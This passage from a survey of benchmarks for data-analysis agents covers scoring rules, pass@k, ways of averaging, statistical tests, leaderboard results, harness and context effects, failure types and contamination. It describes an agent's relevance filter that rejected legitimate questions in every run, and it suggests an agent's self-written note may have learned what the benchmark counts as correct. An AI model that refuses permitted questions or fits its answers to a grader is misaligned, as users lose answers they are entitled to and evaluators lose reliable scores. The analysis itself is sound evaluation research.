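If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 1 point, the agent should answer only if it is more than 50% sure, and with a penalty of 4 points, only if it is more than 80% sure. *Beyond the Document* (2026) scores an answer −1 if it is materially wrong or if the agent should have declined the question. It reports the rate of these answers separately from the success rate. The agent should decline 35% of the questions, so one that refused everything could succeed on about a third of the test. The builders chose that proportion deliberately and don't present it as typical of real users.

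Benchmarks need a separate check for whether an agent declines questions it has enough evidence to answer. *Evaluating Enterprise Analytics Agents* includes one, which its agent passed 65% of the time in a fast mode and 100% in a slower reasoning mode. A benchmark with no unanswerable questions would count these refusals as ordinary failures, and a developer could mistake them for calculation errors.

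### Scoring partly correct answers

Most of these benchmarks give no partial credit. SpatialBench fails a response if any field is outside the tolerance, and Hex can fail an agent that did nearly everything right but drew the wrong conclusion. All-or-nothing grading is simple and suits people who will act on the whole answer, but it gives a list with one extra clinic the same score as a list of the wrong clinics.

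A set of answers can receive partial credit. For the question about latest inspections, the agent that returned C1, C2, C3 and C4 listed all three correct clinics plus one incorrect one, so its F1 score is 0.86. The same list scores 0 under an exact-match rule and 1 under DAB's rule.

For single numbers, *SkillSmith* (2026) checks each answer at five tolerances (0%, 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%) and awards the fraction of them it passes. In the larger health authority, the wrong share of 32.5% would pass at 5% and 10% and score 0.4. The graded score is used to improve an agent during development, when closeness may be a useful signal. Published accuracy figures normally use the 0% tolerance. For a derived indicator, closeness is a poor guide to how much of the method was right, because forgetting a filter may move a share by 1% in one database and by 25% in another.

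Giving credit for structure has a similar weakness. Argo-Bench checks the data behind each dashboard in two stages, first the structure and then the values. Of 1,750 data sources that passed the first stage, 1,171 (66.9%) scored zero on the second. If the benchmark gave half marks for structure, those sources would earn them despite their wrong values.

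## What agents score and what the scores measure

A checker marks each answer right or wrong, and the benchmark's builders combine hundreds of marks into one percentage. How they combine them can change that percentage by several points and alter the agents' ranking.

### From attempts to a percentage

An agent can answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next, so Ma and colleagues ran each agent five times on every question in DAB. They report pass@k, the estimated chance that at least one of *k* attempts is correct:

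pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here *n* is the number of attempts, *c* is the number of correct ones, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that *k* attempts picked at random from the *n* are all wrong. If an agent gets North's share of open beds right in three of five attempts, pass@1 is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. Only one of the ten possible pairs of attempts has two wrong answers, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Pass@3 is 1 because any three attempts include a correct one.

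Pass@1 is the share of correct attempts and the best guide to what a person who asks once will get. With five attempts per question, pass@5 is the share of questions the agent solved at least once. GPT-5.5 led DAB with a pass@1 of 57%. The best pass@5 was 70%, so even the agent with that score failed all five attempts on about 30% of the questions.

A high pass@5 is little use to someone who cannot tell which of five different figures is right. For a report that must be correct every month, the chance that repeated attempts all succeed matters more. If three of five attempts are correct, three of the ten possible pairs contain two right answers, so the chance that two attempts both succeed is 0.3.

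Voting can combine several attempts into one better answer without an answer key. Zhu and colleagues have their text-to-SQL model write 16 queries for each question, group the queries that return the same result, and pick one from the largest group. Voting doesn't help when the wrong attempts agree, as they did on SynthCorp's question about Bronze loyalty members.

### Averaging by dataset or by question

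Suppose an agent scores 20% on a dataset with ten questions and 100% on a dataset with two. Averaging the two scores gives 60%, while pooling the questions gives 4 right out of 12, or 33%.

DAB averages by dataset, so that datasets with many questions don't dominate. The cost is that small datasets weigh heavily. Each of the two questions in `deps_dev_v1` is worth 2.9 points of the total score, but each of the 13 questions in the customer-management dataset is worth less than half a point. Weighting the published dataset scores by their number of questions gives the pooled figures, and two agents change places:

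| Agent | Averaged by dataset | Pooled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in a plain harness | 52% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code | 48% | 50% |

Gemini's advantage in the first column comes largely from a few small datasets. For example, it scored 73% on the three music questions, while Sonnet scored 13%. Averaging by dataset is useful for estimating how well an agent would do on an unfamiliar database. Pooling the questions makes sense only if the benchmark's mix resembles the work the agent will do.

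### How precise a score is

With about 100 questions, a simpler formula gives nearly the same 95% range as the Wilson interval. For a score *p* on *n* questions, it is

*p* ± 1.96 √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

For 57% on 104 questions, this gives a range of plus or minus 9.5 points. DAB gives every dataset the same weight, which makes its 104 questions about as informative as 75 equally weighted ones and widens the range to about 11 points. Running each question five times narrows it.

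Repeated runs also show that results on individual tasks are less stable than total scores. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), three runs of the same agent on one set of databases differed by at most 2.2 points in total score, but 19–20% of the tasks changed outcome between any two runs. The total stayed fairly stable because about as many tasks went from fail to pass as from pass to fail. A developer who changes a prompt and then sees one failed question pass therefore has little evidence that the change worked.

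Two agents that answer the same questions can be compared more precisely than their separate ranges suggest. In a paired comparison, the questions that both get right or both get wrong drop out, and the test uses only those on which they differ. If *b* questions favour one agent, *c* favour the other, and the agents are equally good, each of these *b* + *c* questions is like a coin toss. The exact McNemar test computes the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one:

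*P* = 2 × Σ C(*b* + *c*, *i*) / 2^(*b* + *c*), summed from *i* = 0 to the smaller of *b* and *c*

Suppose agent A answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and agent B answers 50. The two scores could arise in either of these ways:

| | The agents usually agree | The agents often disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 45 | 25 |
| Only A right | 15 | 35 |
| Only B right | 5 | 25 |
| Both wrong | 35 | 15 |
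| *P* | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The 10-point lead is fairly good evidence in the left column but weak evidence in the right one. Readers can't tell the two cases apart when a leaderboard lists only the totals.

Rumiantsau and Fokeev used this test to compare how each of three models answered 100 questions about a retail company with only the schema and with an added document that defined the company's measures. The document raised scores by 17 to 23 points, and the largest *P* value was 0.0015. The 100 questions were enough to detect the document's effect but not to distinguish the three models from one another under either condition.

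### Headline scores

In *Which Part of the Context Layer Does the Work?*, Ye (2026) ran four models on DABstep and collected the highest scores other teams have reported on it. The table lists these scores alongside the main results for the other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Date | Model and harness | Score | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAB, 104 questions | 2026 | GPT-5.5 in Codex | 57% | Ma and colleagues |
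| DAB, public submissions | mid-2026 | various | "85%+" | Hex |
| DABstep, hard tasks | February 2025 | o3-mini in a plain harness | 16% | Egg and colleagues |
| DABstep, hard tasks | 2026 | top validated entry, with prepared helper functions | 90% | Ye |
| BIRD leaderboard | August 2026 | best text-to-SQL system | 82% | Zhu and colleagues |
| DataBench | mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 in Hex's workspace | 85% | Hex |
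| ClickHouse's warehouse | September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 in ClickHouse's harness | 76.6% | Brown |
| SynthCorp | 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 with files and a command line | 88.8% | Zhang and colleagues |

Newer models than these already exist and would probably score higher on most of the benchmarks.

The two DAB scores are 28 points apart, and some of the gap probably comes from differences between the question sets. In March 2026, the leaderboard page, UC Berkeley EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark*, listed 54 questions on 12 datasets. The later paper has 104 questions on 17 datasets, and the five datasets with ten questions each account exactly for the difference. Without these five hard datasets, GPT-5.5 would average 63% instead of 57%, Gemini 60% instead of 52%, and Sonnet 50% instead of 48%. Submissions that used the smaller set would therefore score higher even if their agents were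 no better.

Better models explain more of the difference in scores. In *What Happens When the Model Eats the Stack?*, Patel, Jha and colleagues (2026) ran three generations of OpenAI models on DAB in the same harness, Codex. With no engineering specific to the task, GPT-5.6 Sol, from mid-2026, scored over 35 points higher than o3, from early 2025. Teams can also gain many more points by preparing their agents for a leaderboard's databases, as the experiments with context below show.

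Most of the rise in DABstep scores comes from material prepared for the agents in advance. Egg, Iglesias and colleagues (2025) reported in *Data Agent Benchmark for Multi-step Reasoning (DABStep)* that the best agent scored 16% at launch. According to Ye, general-purpose agents on the leaderboard still score around 20–26% on the hard tasks, including one that uses GPT-5.4, a much later model. Scores near 90% and above come from systems with prepared material. The database company MotherDuck reached about 88% by letting an agent search for relevant documentation, 93% by adding comments and ready-made functions to the database, and 100% with a layered set of definitions that a large model refined repeatedly.

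This works because DABstep's questions repeat. Ye replaced the merchants, months and other details with placeholders and found 113 distinct question templates, 12 of which cover half the benchmark. Two database views containing the fee rules were enough to answer 176 of the 332 hard tasks in Ye's set, and all 176 answers were correct. A score of 90% on DABstep is therefore good evidence that a team can encode one company's fee rules, but weak evidence of how its agent would handle another company's data. Adyen and Hugging Face have closed the validated ranking on their *DABstep Leaderboard* to new entries and announced a second version of the benchmark.

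Scores on BIRD's leaderboard rose more slowly, from just under 70% in 2024 to 82% in August 2026. Zhu and colleagues measured GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra and Claude Fable 5 in the mid-80s. Their own model, trained on corrected examples, passed BIRD's human score of 92.96% by voting among 16 queries. They measured this on BIRD items that experts had corrected, but the human score predates the corrections, so the comparison with people is approximate. The faulty reference answers described earlier also make small differences on the original leaderboard hard to interpret.

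The results from Hex, ClickHouse and SynthCorp can't be ranked together, because each test has its own questions, data and marking rules. Some points are also lost because of the marking. Zhang and colleagues found that the form of the answer caused 56% of Opus 5.5's failed runs.

Companies sometimes publish accuracy figures for their internal agents. Anthropic reports about 95% accuracy from Claude, which handles 95% of the company's business analytics queries. That accuracy is far above most scores in the table, but employees' everyday questions probably include many easy ones, and the agent can use definitions that Anthropic's staff maintain. Kerner (2026), in *OpenAI's new data agent skips a benchmark*, reports that OpenAI launched a data agent in September 2026 without publishing an accuracy figure, though it had compared the agent internally with its own tools.

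### What the harness adds

Changing the harness can change the score for the same model. At DABstep's launch, reasoning models scored 0% with the standard prompt that worked for chat models. They left code blocks unclosed or tried to answer in a single turn. o3-mini scored 16% only after Egg and colleagues wrote a separate prompt for reasoning models.

More elaborate harnesses don't always help. *An Iterative LangGraph Agent for Text-to-SQL* (Rao, Swarnakar and Syed, 2026) compares two agents built on the same model to answer questions about crime in Chicago. One wrote a query and ran it. The other also rejected irrelevant questions and retried any query that failed a check. With example queries in the prompt, the simple agent scored 91.5% and the elaborate one 87.5%. The retries repaired every invalid query, but the relevance filter rejected the same eight legitimate questions out of 96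 in every run. With a one-sentence prompt, which produced many invalid queries, the elaborate agent did better.

The marking method affected scores more than the choice of agent did. The simple agent scored 91.5% when a language model helped mark its answers and 83.5% when a program compared the results directly.

Patel and colleagues found that specialised designs lose their advantage as models improve. On TAG-Bench, whose questions require both a database and general knowledge, a specialised text-to-SQL system beat the Codex agent when both used o3. With later models, Codex was more accurate and used fewer tokens. A step that compensates for weak planning or debugging becomes unnecessary, or even counterproductive, once the model no longer has that weakness.

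### Cost and effort

The most expensive agent isn't always the most accurate. Over DAB's 520 runs per agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cost $705 (about $1.36 per run), GPT-5.5 $484 ($0.93) and Gemini 3.1 Pro $294 ($0.57). Ma and colleagues attribute much of Sonnet's extra cost to its splitting the work into many small commands, while GPT-5.5 typically wrote one large program that inspected the data, ran the queries and combined the results.

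At the top of ClickHouse's ranking, small gains in accuracy are expensive. Brown spent $52 to run Claude Fable 5.1 on the 201 questions and $1 to run DeepSeek V4 Flash, which scored 65.7%. Fable answered 22 more questions correctly for the extra $51, or about $2.30 each. That is a low price if a wrong figure would waste an hour of an analyst's time, but a high one for casual questions asked thousands of times a day. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than a quarter as much as Fable and scored 2 points lower. That gap is about four questions, too few to establish which of the two is more accurate.

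Newer models also use fewer turns and tokens per question. In the tests by Patel and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol took about a quarter as many turns on DAB as o3 and used less than half as many tokens.

Most models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and raising it usually costs more. In Hex's tests, only Claude Fable 5 kept improving as the setting rose. Claude Opus 5 did best at the "high" setting and got worse at the two above it. Hex's explanation is that programmers can run tests to see when their code works, but analysts have no similar way to know when to stop. A model that keeps reasoning can abandon a simple, correct answer. Luna, the smallest of the GPT-5.6 models, also gained from extra effort. Near its top setting, it almost matched the larger Sol at about one-fourteenth of the cost.

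### Why agents fail

Ma and colleagues sort failed runs on DAB into five types, and Brown uses the same five for ClickHouse's questions. The clinic examples in this table are invented. The DAB shares cover runs that finished with a wrong answer, which two different language models labelled.

| Type of failure | Clinic example | DAB, labels by GPT-5 | DAB, labels by GPT-5.4 | ClickHouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
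| No attempt | the agent gives up before querying anything | 1% | 1% | none for most leading models, up to 34% for the weakest |
| Wrong plan | it averages the three districts' bed rates to get the overall rate | 31% | 42% | 53–82% |
| Wrong data | it reads an outdated copy of `clinics` | 11% | 13% | 28% for Fable 5.1, 19–23% for models ranked near it |
| Wrong implementation | it filters on `'Open'` when the value is `open` | 57% | 44% | at most 15% for Fable 5.1 |
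| Runtime error | a query times out | excluded | excluded | close to none |

Faulty implementation is the most common cause of failure on DAB, while faulty planning is the most common on ClickHouse's questions. Differences in the data probably explain much of this. DAB has damaged join keys and hidden facts, which can make an agent fail even if its plan is sound. ClickHouse's rebuilt warehouse has clean keys and tidy columns, so an agent has fewer ways to go wrong once it has chosen the right calculation.

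The labels are another possible cause, because the two models agreed only moderately on most of them. It is often unclear whether an error lies in the plan or in its implementation. An agent that fails to exclude closed clinics may never have planned to exclude them, or may have planned to and left the filter out of its code. Brown gives no comparable check of the ClickHouse labels, so the exact shares are less certain than the broad contrast.

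Patel and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol assign each failed run on DAB and TAG-Bench to one of five causes. More than 60% of that model's own remaining failures came from three of them: misreading the question, using the wrong tables or measures, and mismatching identifiers. The team calls these failures of knowledge about the data environment. The 11% that Ma and colleagues attribute to wrong data is not directly comparable, because DAB's scheme would probably count a misread question as a wrong plan and a mismatched identifier as a wrong implementation. The two teams also studied different models, and mistakes in running code become rarer as models improve.

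Different schemes suggest different remedies. Ma and colleagues propose better tools for extracting dates and names from text. Patel and colleagues propose that databases store knowledge about their own contents for agents to reuse. Agents could also improve by changing their plans more readily. Shreya Shankar, one of DAB's creators, found that agents often wrote a plan first and kept to it even after the data contradicted it, according to a summary of her talk in hamel.dev's *Evals for Data Agents*.

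### How much added context helps

Several teams have measured the effect of context by testing the same model on the same questions with and without extra information. Ma and colleagues gave agents a description of the tables and hints about faults in the data. Patel and colleagues let GPT-5.6 Sol study 12 sample runs and the databases in DAB, write itself a short note, and use the note on the remaining questions. Zhang and colleagues added the one document that best matched each question.

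Ye wrote a file for DABstep, called a "data contract", that explains the columns and fee rules and lets an agent look up one entry at a time. Ye then removed all the explanations but left the file's structure and the agent's tools unchanged, which isolates the effect of the explanations. *Living Context Graphs* (2026) describes a test on BIRD questions that depend on conventions missing from the schema. In one condition, the model received the five most similar past questions. In another, which covered a wider set of questions, it received a software-generated catalog.

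| Test | Added context | Change in score, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, DAB | hints about faults | −2 to +4 |
| Ma and colleagues, DAB | table descriptions and hints | +2 to +5 |
| *Living Context Graphs*, BIRD | generated catalog | +5 |
| *Living Context Graphs*, BIRD | five similar past questions | +11 |
| Zhang and colleagues, SynthCorp | one document | +9 to +17 |
| Patel and colleagues, DAB | the agent's own note | +19 |
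| Rumiantsau and Fokeev, retail data | a document of definitions | +17 to +23 |
| Ye, DABstep hard tasks | explanations in the data contract | +26 to +36 |

Context helps most when it contains something the agent needs and can't find by itself. In the clinic database, a description of the three tables saves an agent a few steps, but the agent could have listed the tables anyway. A memo with the rule that official bed figures exclude closed clinics changes the answer from 25% to 33.3%, and the agent couldn't have found that rule in the tables. If 40 of 100 questions depend on such rules and an agent applies them correctly three times out of four, supplying them adds up to 30 points. The gain can't exceed 5 points if only five questions depend on them.

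DAB's descriptions are mostly of the first kind. Its agents can explore the databases and get hints that the identifiers are damaged, but the hints don't repair them. DABstep's questions are at the other extreme, because nearly all the hard ones depend on the same fee rules. In those rules, an empty field means a fee applies to every value, and a model that reads it as "unknown" gets the wrong fee without triggering an error. The questions in Sikaria's test of a company's agent, described earlier, also depended heavily on unwritten rules, and added context produced a very large gain there too.

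The agent's other sources of information also matter. Rumiantsau and Fokeev's models had one attempt and couldn't look anything up, so they relied entirely on the document. When Zhang and colleagues let agents search the files over several steps, removing a ready-made glossary changed scores by less than 3 points, because the stronger agents found the same definitions in the original documents.

The two results on DAB are the most puzzling in the table. The builders' descriptions and hints added at most 5 points, while a note of about 2.5 kilobytes that an agent wrote for itself added 19. The note came from sample runs, so it could record which approaches worked, whereas the hints only list problems to watch for. The note may also have taught the agent what kinds of answers the benchmark tends to count as correct, which would not carry over to other databases. The sample is also small. Patel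 and colleagues worked with 12 datasets, which suggests they used the 54-question version of DAB. That would leave 42 questions for testing, so a gain of 19 points would be about eight questions.

More context can also lower accuracy. When Patel and colleagues had the agent write a much longer note about the schema (162 kilobytes), accuracy fell slightly. In SynthCorp's logistics company, adding a document lowered the scores of all three models, with the largest drop from 67% to 47%, though on only 19 tasks.

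The form of the context matters as much as its length. When Ye pasted the fee rules into a long prompt, the models wrote all the necessary conditions for a task only 3–9% of the time. When they could look up one rule at a time, they did so 39–98% of the time. One of the four models did no better on hard tasks with the long prompt than with the schema alone.

Giving agents past queries has had mixed results. In *Living Context Graphs*, adding five similar questions raised accuracy from 13% to 24% over a model that had only the schema, on BIRD questions selected because the schema doesn't show their conventions. But when Anthropic gave its internal agent access to thousands of old queries, accuracy changed by less than a point, according to the website i-SCOOP. That agent already had maintained definitions, so the old queries probably added little. Anthropic also had a model generate definitions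 from raw tables and old queries, but these did worse than a smaller set written by people because they repeated the ambiguities they were supposed to remove.

These experiments also show how much a benchmark score can differ from an agent's performance at work. dbt Labs' *What data agent benchmarks do and don't tell us* points out that most benchmarks treat learning from past mistakes as cheating and make the agent start each question afresh. An agent at a company can keep notes, and a colleague can correct them.

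### Contamination and tuning

An agent can also score well because its model saw the benchmark in training. In the test described earlier, Brown asked models to complete benchmark questions. The model that remembered most reached a similarity of 0.89 on Spider's development questions. On ClickHouse's private questions, the models averaged 0.064, and only one of 1,200 continuations reached 0.5.

The Spider result helps interpret the low figure because it confirms that the method detects memorised questions. Brown also asked the models for the identifiers of organizations in the rebuilt warehouse. The identifiers are random, so a model could know them only if it had seen the data, and none of the 650 attempts produced one.

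The test measures only whether a model remembers the questions. A model that can recite a Spider question may still have to work out the query, so a similarity of 0.89 doesn't show how much memory raises the model's score. A low similarity is stronger evidence, since a model that can't continue any of the questions is unlikely to have learned their answers.

Withholding the answers gives only partial protection. DABstep's builders hide most of theirs, but Ye recovered 59 answers to hard tasks from public sources. According to Ye, the team at the top of DABstep's validated ranking chose its helper functions by checking them against the benchmark's correct answers, which the rules allow. Brown's probe would not detect this, because the knowledge of the test is in the functions rather than the model.
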